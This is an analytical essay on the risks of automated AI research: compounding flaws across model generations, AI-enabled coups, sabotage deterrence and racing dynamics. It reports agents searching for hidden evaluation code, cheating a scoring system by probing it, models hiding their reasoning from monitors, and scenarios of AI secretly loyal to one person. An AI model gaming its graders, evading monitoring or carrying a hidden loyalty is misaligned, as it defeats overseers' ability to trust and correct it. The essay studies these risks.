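Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors they did not catch for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They could not have investigated an incident of this size in the time they had without the model's help. A company with automated research would depend on AI in this way every day, and Chan and colleagues note that recent generations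 of models have become harder to oversee.

Flaws can also pass from a model to its successors. An AI system that does AI research might write the training tasks for the next model and grade its answers. If that system tends to cheat, it may accidentally or deliberately produce graders that reward cheating. Such a habit can take hold even when people are in charge. OpenAI's training records show that during a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what the model did in July. Erasing the message board removed the agents' notes, but not any habits the model had learned while the first board was in use.

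A toy calculation shows how small risks of this kind could add up. Suppose that an AI system with sound aims has a 95% chance of building a successor with sound aims, and that nobody ever repairs a flaw. After ten generations, the probability that the aims are still sound is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

At 99% per generation, the result would be 90%, and keeping it at 95% would require a success rate of about 99.5% each time.

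The 95% is invented, and the real chance could change from one generation to the next. If people caught and repaired half of the failures before the next generation, the result would rise to 78%. If later systems were better at hiding their flaws, the result would fall. Speed matters because it leaves people less time to find a flaw before the next system inherits it. The formula leaves this out, so it gives the same risk for ten generations whether they take ten years or one.

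Faster progress also leaves less time between a warning and its consequences. OpenAI staff saw the first signs in late May, and the company began to stop the runs about eight weeks later, on 19 July. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' central estimate, AI would advance as much in eight weeks as it now does in about a year and a half. People could then have to stop a system far more capable than the one that had worried them.

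OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants such shutdowns to be fully automatic, which would make the response faster but leave more of the decision to machines.

### Can safety research keep pace?

AI can also speed up AI safety research. If safety research sped up as much as other AI research, researchers could understand each new model as well as they would have at a slower pace. The best evidence for this hope is an April 2026 Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents outperformed two human researchers.

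Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how a weak AI model can train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers:

(S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the performance of the weak model, C is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers, and S is what it achieves with only the weak model's guidance. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that brings it to 70% recovers half the gap.

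Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code. They proposed and tested their own ideas and recovered 97% within five days. The copies worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The result is impressive, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the problem was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective measure of success. People had also chosen the question and built the scoring. The agents could submit their work for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. The 97% therefore probably overstates how well the methods work in general. When the researchers applied the best one to new kinds of data, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics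 and 47% in coding. Another successful method worked in mathematics but worsened the results in coding.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. They suspect they didn't set up the trial well. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' ideas work on large models, though one failed attempt doesn't rule it out.

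The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the weak model. Others uncovered correct answers by changing individual predictions and seeing how the score changed. The researchers caught the cheating and disqualified the results. Like the agents at OpenAI, these agents had tried to get around the scoring, even though their work was supposed to help people supervise AI.

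This approach is therefore limited by the need for trustworthy scoring. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in safety research to shift from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't exploit. At present, they can check the agents' ideas in much less time than they would need to come up with them. They expect this to change if agents keep optimising only for results, because some of the methods may become too strange for people to verify.

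Anthropic suggests that if agents found a general method for weak supervisors to train stronger models, people could use it to train AI to judge research that has no clear score. Success would make further safety work easier to automate. But people would first have to show that the method also works on problems whose answers they can't check, and the experiment used problems with known answers.

Safety research could fall behind capabilities research even if AI speeds it up a great deal. Suppose AI makes people eight times faster at 90% of capabilities work but at only 50% of safety work, because more safety work depends on human judgement. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research would then go 4.7 times as fast and safety research only 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has measured these shares, but Anthropic says that safety research more often involves problems that are hard to score.

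A company can make up some of the difference by moving people and computing power to safety, as in Gan's scenario. OpenAI did this after the attack. It paused some training, reassigned staff to security and alignment, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of this type. OpenAI says these steps caused significant costs and delays, so a company in a close race has a reason not to take them before something goes wrong.

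## AI-enabled coups: how accelerated development could concentrate power

If safety research did keep pace, AI systems would reliably do what their owners told them, and an owner could tell them to seize power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the most detailed study of this danger, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It uses scenarios to argue that a small group, or even one person, could take over a state, including an established democracy, with AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try.

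Seizing a state has always taken many willing people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as they could keep the rest of the army from intervening, but even a few battalions include many people who might refuse or reveal the plot. In mature democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

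AI could do the work of the people a new ruler would otherwise depend on. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, because the ruler could run the economy without the strikers. The ruler could also replace the supporters who had helped with the coup, and so would not need to keep them happy.

### AI that obeys one person

In the simplest scenarios, an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that put its leader's orders first. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots to replace its soldiers as tensions with a rival power rise. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the hurry nobody decides which takes priority. The robots will therefore carry out illegal orders in some situations.

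In another scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead. The leaders in these scenarios may want obedient staff for ordinary reasons, but they gain the means to seize power even if they aren't planning a coup.

AI could be trained to obey the law, but somebody would still have to decide what the law means in a constitutional crisis. If AI systems follow the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those people gain a great deal of hidden power. If the systems defer to a court, the judges could stage a coup, which they can't do today because soldiers would ignore a ruling that put the court in charge of the government. If the systems interpret the text of the law themselves, someone may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing the rules against a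 huge number of unlikely cases, which would catch many mistakes but wouldn't settle who should decide what the law means.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also work for someone secretly. This would be hard to arrange at a large AI company today, because training a model to deceive takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. Automated research would remove those colleagues, so a chief executive could order the AI systems doing the research to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors.

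Forethought's main scenario is set in 2030, after the US government has merged frontier AI development into one project under a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they design. No outside body has AI good enough to find it. The army deploys drones and tanks that the systems designed, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House.

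The army in this story tests its weapons carefully but too late, because the AI that designed them was already compromised. A secret loyalty could pass from model to model in the same way as an accidental flaw, except that each generation tries to preserve it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aim until they can act on it. These are far from a loyalty that survives several generations of retraining and hostile audits, and detection methods will also improve. An auditor whose own AI is nearly as good as the company's has a reasonable chance of finding such a loyalty, but an auditor who is years behind probably doesn't.

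### Exclusive access

A small group with sole access to the strongest AI systems could also seize power without any loyal AI inside the government or army. If the army had deployed autonomous weapons, the group could hack them. If not, the group could secretly build its own, with no human workers to raise the alarm. It could also use superhuman advice on propaganda and legal loopholes to win power by more conventional means.

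Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink as training costs rise and governments centralise research. It acknowledges some contrary evidence but considers it weaker. The most expensive training runs came from only four groups between 2000 and 2020, but from more than twenty after that. Developers that fall behind can also catch up cheaply or steal a leader's models.

Access to the newest models may narrow within companies too. Many employees now use them because their work requires it. If AI does that work, perhaps only a few executives will need access, and they may be able to demand versions without safety restrictions. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report.

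For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release.

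Participants who expected secrecy usually argued that a release would help competitors and that companies would rather use scarce computing power for their own research. Those who expected releases mainly argued that AI companies need revenue to satisfy investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the exact proportions mean little, but the commercial argument is still a good one. If a model becomes worth more to a company's own research than customers would pay for it, the company loses an important reason to release it.

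### The proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that AI developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, and that they log and review how staff use the models. Independent auditors should have access to the models' internals and training data so they can search for hidden loyalties. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. Developers should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places so people can detect tampering.

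For the military, the study recommends that no single person direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. Armies should buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, because otherwise one compromised model could corrupt all their systems. Each weapon should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. More speculatively, governments could bar autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

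The study recommends giving the public access to most of AI's strategic and political abilities. It also recommends giving hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems and having several government bodies oversee weapons research. This is a compromise, since wide access makes a coup harder but terrorism easier.

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup may also be powerful enough to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that outside oversight is harder to remove than a company's own rules, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. Leaders also have a selfish reason to agree to safeguards now, while none of them knows who would win. These replies are plausible for a company under a functioning government, but less convincing when the would-be usurper is the head of that government.

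### How a short lead becomes a large one

Most of these scenarios become more likely if one group gets far ahead, and acceleration could turn a small head start into such a lead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software alone would deliver three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. In that case, a company with a four-month lead would be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a barely coherent model from 2019.

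The growth formula for fully automated research gives a slower version of this effect. As an illustration, let t* be 1.67 years, so that the leader reaches ten times the old pace after a year and a half, and suppose that a rival follows the same path three months later. The leader's pace after t years, as a multiple of the old one, is

1 / (1 − t/1.67)

and the rival's is the same with t − 0.25 in place of t. The last column of the table measures the gap in capability by how long it would take to close at the old pace.

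| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 3 months |
| 10 | 2× | 1.5× | 5 months |
| 15 | 4× | 2.5× | 9 months |
| 18 | 10× | 4× | 18 months |

The rival stays exactly three months behind the leader, so the gap in capability equals the leader's progress over the last three months and widens as the leader speeds up. With the central estimate of 0.39 for k, the leader could eventually run about ten times as many AI researchers as the rival on the same number of chips, up from one and a half times as many at the start.

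This illustration assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and that both have the same chips. Its progress is also much slower than in Davidson's scenario, since the formula gives less than five months' worth in the first four months. If Ord is right that the pace eventually settles, the gap would stop widening. At a steady tenfold pace, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

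It is hard to say how much power an 18-month lead would confer. In the year to March 2026, the length of software tasks that Anthropic's best model could complete with a 50% success rate grew eightfold. An advantage of that kind would probably decide a contest between hackers, but it wouldn't by itself defeat an army.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rival states face the same problem, and they can respond with military force. If a modest lead in military research could become decisive during an intelligence explosion, a state that is falling behind has a reason to attack before that happens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to turn this danger into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

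*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would watch each other's AI projects and threaten to disable any that came close to giving one side total dominance. They could begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to deter every state from trying to build superintelligence alone.

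Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works by prevention, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of nuclear retaliation kept the superpowers from attacking each other, but a saboteur does not have to wait for an attack or even admit responsibility. The targets are vulnerable because large data centres are hard to hide underground, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile.

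In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the deterrence argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that might use sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show several points at which deterrence could fail.

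China might not expect to lose everything, for example, because even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads might survive an attempt. That would make an American victory less complete, so China would feel less urgency to attack. China might also fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by stealing the American models.

Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his co-authors point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well carry on and hope the programme survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can still make the programme slower and more expensive, and that a state that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage, but Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede the point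 about deterrence. If the threat fails, the plan depends on attacks that work without starting a war.

Another difficulty is deciding when to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter fully autonomous AI research, but companies approach it gradually. Anthropic automated about a quarter of its research within months in 2026, without any obvious moment for a rival to object. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has brought down its power grid. But bringing down a power grid is a single, unmistakable act, and a vague threat is less useful against a rival who advances a little every week.

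David Abecassis raises the possibility of autonomous research producing superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts are for months or years. In the illustration above, rivals would have well over a year to respond.

Security may be the hardest problem, because leaving AI projects open to sabotage by rival states also leaves them open to people who would misuse them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as drastic escalation. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might want. But Forethought considers strong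 security essential against hidden loyalties, and weak security also makes it easier for criminals to steal models.

Other analysts at RAND prefer strategies that do not rely on this vulnerability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI sector more resilient, much as the nuclear powers made their rivalry more stable during the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and reassurance in place of threats of preventive war. These approaches reduce the temptation to strike first but leave other states with less leverage over one that decides to race.

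The case for MAIM also counts against an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist whether or not anyone adopted their plan. If they are right, a state that starts an explosion on its own risks being attacked, and the expected harm from that war should be weighed against the explosion's benefits.

### Whether spreading capabilities would preserve the balance

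The main reason to be less concerned is that AI capabilities spread quickly. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best one in early December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in hacking, which matters more for a coup.

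At today's pace these lags are short, and a company whose models are six months ahead of those anyone can download can't dominate a country. The real gap is larger, though, because the lags are measured between public models, and companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. A three-month lag would also matter much more if progress were ten times faster. And downloading a model doesn't provide the chips to run it, so a newspaper or a court could run a few copies while a leading company ran millions.

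Diffusion also depends partly on the leaders' choices. Developers can train cheaper models on the outputs of better ones, a method called distillation. One researcher in the study by Field and colleagues expected companies to withhold their best models partly for this reason. If the leaders stop releasing their best models during an explosion, followers will have less to learn from just as the gap starts to widen.

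Defenders gain from AI too. Chan and colleagues think progress in fields where defence has the advantage could even make the world more stable. Even in computer security, though, people may take time to approve and install the fixes that AI proposes. Forethought's plan to give hacking tools to defenders first would help, as long as several parties monitor how the defenders use them.

Courts, legislatures and regulators could use AI too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for negotiation and policy advice now, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI. But better tools won't speed up a procedure if the law fixes its timing. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, which may have delayed the approval of a Covid vaccine. If AI advanced ten times faster than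 it does today, it would make five months' worth of today's progress in those 15 days. Legislatures can shorten notice periods for emergencies, but they would have to do so beforehand.

An oversight body also needs AI that the people it oversees do not control. If a parliament's only source of advanced AI is the company it is investigating, a hidden loyalty in that AI could corrupt the investigation. Competition between several developers is therefore useful even when none is especially trustworthy, because one developer's AI can be used to check another's.

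### When regulation concentrates power

A government could also concentrate power by slowing AI down. Chan and colleagues warn about a regulator that restrains every company except its favourite. Under the same formula, if the regulator stopped only the rival for six months, the rival's lag would grow from three months to nine. When the leader reached ten times the old pace, the rival would be at 1.8 times the old pace and almost three years behind in capability, instead of a year and a half.

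The leading company could push for such a rule. Forethought expects a leader to lobby for restrictions on its competitors and to cite national security, particularly during a war or cold war. Critics already accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture with his pacing plan. Even a fair rule can help incumbents if only large companies can afford to comply. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting and auditing requirements to companies at the frontier or above some capability threshold, which would reduce the burden on smaller followers.

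The most extreme measure would be to merge all frontier development into one national project. That could end the domestic race, free resources for safety and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But it would also create the conditions of the Reeves scenario, in which the army depends on a single supplier and no outsider has good enough AI to audit the project. Forethought advises against centralisation unless other dangers require it. If governments do centralise, Forethought wants legislatures, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several organisations to sell access to its models.

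Emergency powers raise the same concern. A president who could shut down any data centre to stop a runaway AI could also shut down one that the opposition or the press relies on. Requiring a court to review each shutdown soon afterwards would limit this abuse without delaying the response to a real emergency.

### Whether a slower explosion would help

A slower explosion would shrink the leader's advantage if the lag between developers did not grow. If a rule limited all developers to twice today's pace, a three-month lag would amount to at most six months of today's progress, compared with two and a half years at a steady tenfold pace. Auditors, courts and rival states would also have more time to react.

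If the rule makes everyone stop on the same day, the leader keeps its lead. The rival catches up in three months if each developer instead has to stop at the same level of capability. This second rule does more to prevent a concentration of power, but it also removes the margin that Bostrom wants the leader to use for safety. Several equally advanced developers would then have to agree on when to continue, because any that waited alone would fall behind.

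The limit also has to cover secret projects and systems that companies use only internally. If it exempts the military, power could shift from companies to generals. A slow explosion also gives the leading developer more time to buy chips and to lobby against competitors or sabotage them, so governments would have to enforce competition law and protect rivals from attack.

Slowing AI development does the least to prevent coups that use AI that openly obeys one person, because a head of state with an obedient robot army doesn't need a technological lead over anyone. In that case, the extra time helps only if legislatures use it to decide whose orders the robots must refuse.

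## Jeff Clune and the start-up Recursive: building self-improving AI on purpose

Some researchers know these dangers well and are openly trying to build self-improving AI anyway. One of them is Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) in 2026 to do this. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that urged humanity to make AI safety a priority, and he says he has lost many nights' sleep over whether to do this work.

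Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs the company. The Next Web (2026) lists eight founders, including Tim Rocktäschel from Google DeepMind, Yuandong Tian from Meta and Josh Tobin from OpenAI. Recursive came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million from investors, who valued it at $4.65 billion. According to The Decoder, Google's venture capital arm, GV, and the firm Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia took part. In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would spend $410 million over several years on Amazon's cloud computing. In that announcement, Socher summarized the idea as "AI is code, and AI can code".

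### What Recursive has built so far

Recursive plans to automate AI research first and then extend the method to other sciences. Clune specialises in open-ended algorithms, which look for a harder problem after solving one instead of stopping, and build on what they have learned. In Schlak's (2026) Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Clune compares this to how scientists use each result to choose their next experiment.

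The company's research system, the Eureka Machine, proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next. It set records on three public benchmarks and then helped build Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* reports that a small team of people and agents made the model from scratch in under four months. For example, the Eureka Machine searched for the best internal layout for the model, and found a way to compress the finished model that needed almost half as many training steps as the team's usual method.

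This is impressive engineering, but AI already does well at this kind of work, where people choose the aim (here, fast coding on a laptop) and benchmarks measure the result. For a self-improvement loop, Flint or a successor would have to make the Eureka Machine itself better at research. Clune gives a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five. Schlak also quotes a sceptic, Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang points out that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that an AI that can't tell whether its changes are good may get stuck after the first round.

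### Clune's reasons

Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* begins with the benefits. Children die of leukaemia, parents decline into Alzheimer's, and many people lack food and clean water. Clune says superintelligence could cure all diseases and create abundance without wrecking the environment, and he thinks these gains will probably outweigh the harm. He gives no numbers, whereas Bostrom tries to count the benefits in years of life. Clune also compares a world that gets superintelligence with one that never does. His reasoning applies equally whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2050, so it doesn't show that anyone should hurry.

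He next argues that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He wants talented people who care about safety to work on it, and says he respects those who refuse.

Clune also argues that the same methods can make AI safer. He cites Rainbow Teaming, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts to find ones that make another model misbehave, saving the most effective prompt for each type of harm and style of attack. Developers can then train the second model to resist these prompts. In a related method, Automated Capability Discovery, one model invents tasks to find out what another can and can't do. Such searches try a far wider range of prompts and tasks than human testers could.

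That is the most useful part of his case, because it describes tools that exist. But a company can build and sell these tools without trying to build superintelligence, so they are a reason to do this research but only a weak reason to found Recursive. A search like this can also record only the faults that its judge recognises, so it may miss faults that nobody has thought to look for.

Clune has documented how open-ended systems surprise their makers. He co-wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of anecdotes, including one in which simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast movement grew very tall and fell over instead. In another paper, he and two colleagues described a tension between control and creativity, in which people want an open-ended algorithm because it finds things they would not have thought of, but therefore can't predict what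 it will do.

Socher is more relaxed. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an on-stage interview in December in which he said that even a factory of robots that build robots would need supplies. That is a fair answer to stories about robot armies, but not to the prospect of a software-driven explosion, which would run on chips that companies already own. He also said that Recursive keeps enough control because it defines the rewards its AI uses to improve.

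Socher's own cautionary tale suggests that an AI can go wrong even when people define its reward. An AI told to raise a customer satisfaction score, he said, will create a million bots to phone in with top ratings. If it is then told that only real customers count, it will give every caller a $1,000 gift certificate. Socher trusts the market to correct such faults, since no company would keep paying for a misaligned AI. A company would certainly notice the gift certificates, but it may not notice a fault that hasn't yet cost it money. OpenAI took several days to discover that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

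### OpenAI's version of the argument

OpenAI has the same goal as Recursive and far more computing power. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was working towards an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning.

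In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company steers its research towards self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. OpenAI has put off making its models better at mathematics because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Yet Pachocki doesn't think researchers should collectively aim to greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term.

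Pachocki thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence, because other people's AI will soon be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and only powerful, aligned AI could protect the rest in time. But he also reports that OpenAI's main method of supervision, monitoring its models' written reasoning, is getting weaker. Newer models can do more without writing anything down, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and he calls for voluntary slowdowns, safety standards with outside enforcement, and international coordination.

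Chief scientists rarely describe their company's research direction and then warn against everyone pursuing it at full speed. Pachocki is probably sincere, and his position is coherent if OpenAI can't change what its rivals do. Clune's position depends on the same condition.

### Does it help if careful people join?

Clune moves very quickly from the claim that someone will build self-improving AI to the separate claim that the world is safer if he helps. The first claim also leaves out the date. By his own forecast, there is an even chance that self-improving AI is more than five years away. If safety research makes progress in the meantime, bringing the date forward does harm even if the technology was certain to arrive.

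The belief can also be self-fulfilling. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the cynical view that AI builders expect somebody else to do it if they don't, and "might as well get rich before they die". The supplement calls this too simple as psychology but says it may contain a grain of truth. Clune's motives are much better than that. Still, if a thousand researchers each conclude that refusing would change nothing, their combined work makes the outcome hard to avoid.

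A rough formula shows what Clune would need to establish. Let q be the chance that the new company is the one that builds the decisive system, d the amount by which its care lowers the risk of catastrophe, P the present risk, s the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, and t the number of years by which the company brings the date forward. Joining makes the world safer if

q · d > s · P · t.

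Suppose Recursive has a 5% chance of being the first to set off an intelligence explosion, and would run a 15% risk where others would run 20%. Its care then lowers the overall risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If safety research is cutting a 20% risk by a tenth each year, a year's delay lowers the risk by two percentage points. Recursive would therefore do more harm than good if it brought the explosion forward by more than about six and a half weeks. These numbers are invented, but a small company can easily be in this position, because its care reduces the risk only if it is first, while its discoveries can speed up everyone.

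Nobody has measured how much Recursive speeds up the race. It has far less money than the leading companies, and its founders would probably have done similar work for their old employers. But it announces its records and lets anyone download Flint, so richer rivals can learn from what works.

It is also unclear how much safer Recursive would be. Clune promises to put safety first and to do more safety work as the technology grows more powerful, but he names no result in his essay that would make the company stop.

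A stronger version of the argument appears in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which describes the writer Scott Alexander's worry that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones build advanced AI first. This is a good reason for a careful person to take a job that a careless one would otherwise fill, but a worse reason to start a company, because that adds a competitor without removing one.

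### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Pachocki's predicament resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI companies. Many of their employees signed a petition saying that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is Company A's.

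| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races either way. B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 3. Promising each other to hold back doesn't help if neither can see what the other is doing, because the promise doesn't change the payoffs.

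Checking changes these incentives. Suppose that if A cheats, B has a probability q of finding out early enough to start racing too, which leaves A with 2 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2q on average. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so it is the better choice if the chance of detection is above one half. Each company could also spend up to 1 on the checks, which is what it gains when both hold back instead of racing.

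In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) analyzes an agreement between two countries to pause. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. It becomes harder to sustain over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a cheater with more chips can advance faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it cheated two years in, which would leave the leader less time to react.

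In this example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, so they are unreliable for planning. The mechanism is more believable, and it implies that a pause of several years would need monitoring to get cheaper over time, or some limit on chips.

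The numbers in the first table may also be wrong. If racing could destroy the racer too, winning alone might be worth 2.5 instead of 4. A would then prefer to hold back as long as B did, and would race only if it feared that B was racing. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence better than the first table does. Both players holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, so reassurance can move them from racing to holding back, which is better for both.

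The payoffs could also be less favourable to safety. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely earn more in each round than two who both develop it safely. If no disaster occurs, the unsafe pair can expect 68 points each over the whole race and the safe pair 59. Safety is better for both only if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 30% would therefore disagree about whether safety is better for both players, even if they agreed about everything else. The experiment's main finding, that falling behind drives players to unsafe choices, is also awkward for Clune, since a new company starts from behind.

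Socher has a different objection to slowing down. Asked about plans for pacing AI, such as Amodei's, he said a pause that everyone joins is "self-serving" for whoever is ahead, because it preserves their lead. That is true if everyone pauses on the same day, but not if everyone has to stop at the same level of capability.

### Authoritarian rivals

When countries are racing, the argument for racing is also a moral one, that democracies must not let an authoritarian state build superintelligence first. American politicians of both parties make similar arguments. Lawfare quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace" China instead of regulating AI companies as Europe does, and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warns that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

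If AI can make a ruler independent of soldiers and officials, it matters a great deal whether courts and elections constrain that ruler beforehand. How much extra danger this justifies depends on how bad an authoritarian victory would be. Suppose a democratic victory is worth 1, an authoritarian victory 0.5 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose also that without a race the democracy has a 50% chance of being first and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and that racing raises the democracy's chance to 80%. Racing is then worthwhile up to a 25% risk of catastrophe. If an authoritarian victory is worth 0.8, because life under it would still be mostly good, the limit falls to about 16%.

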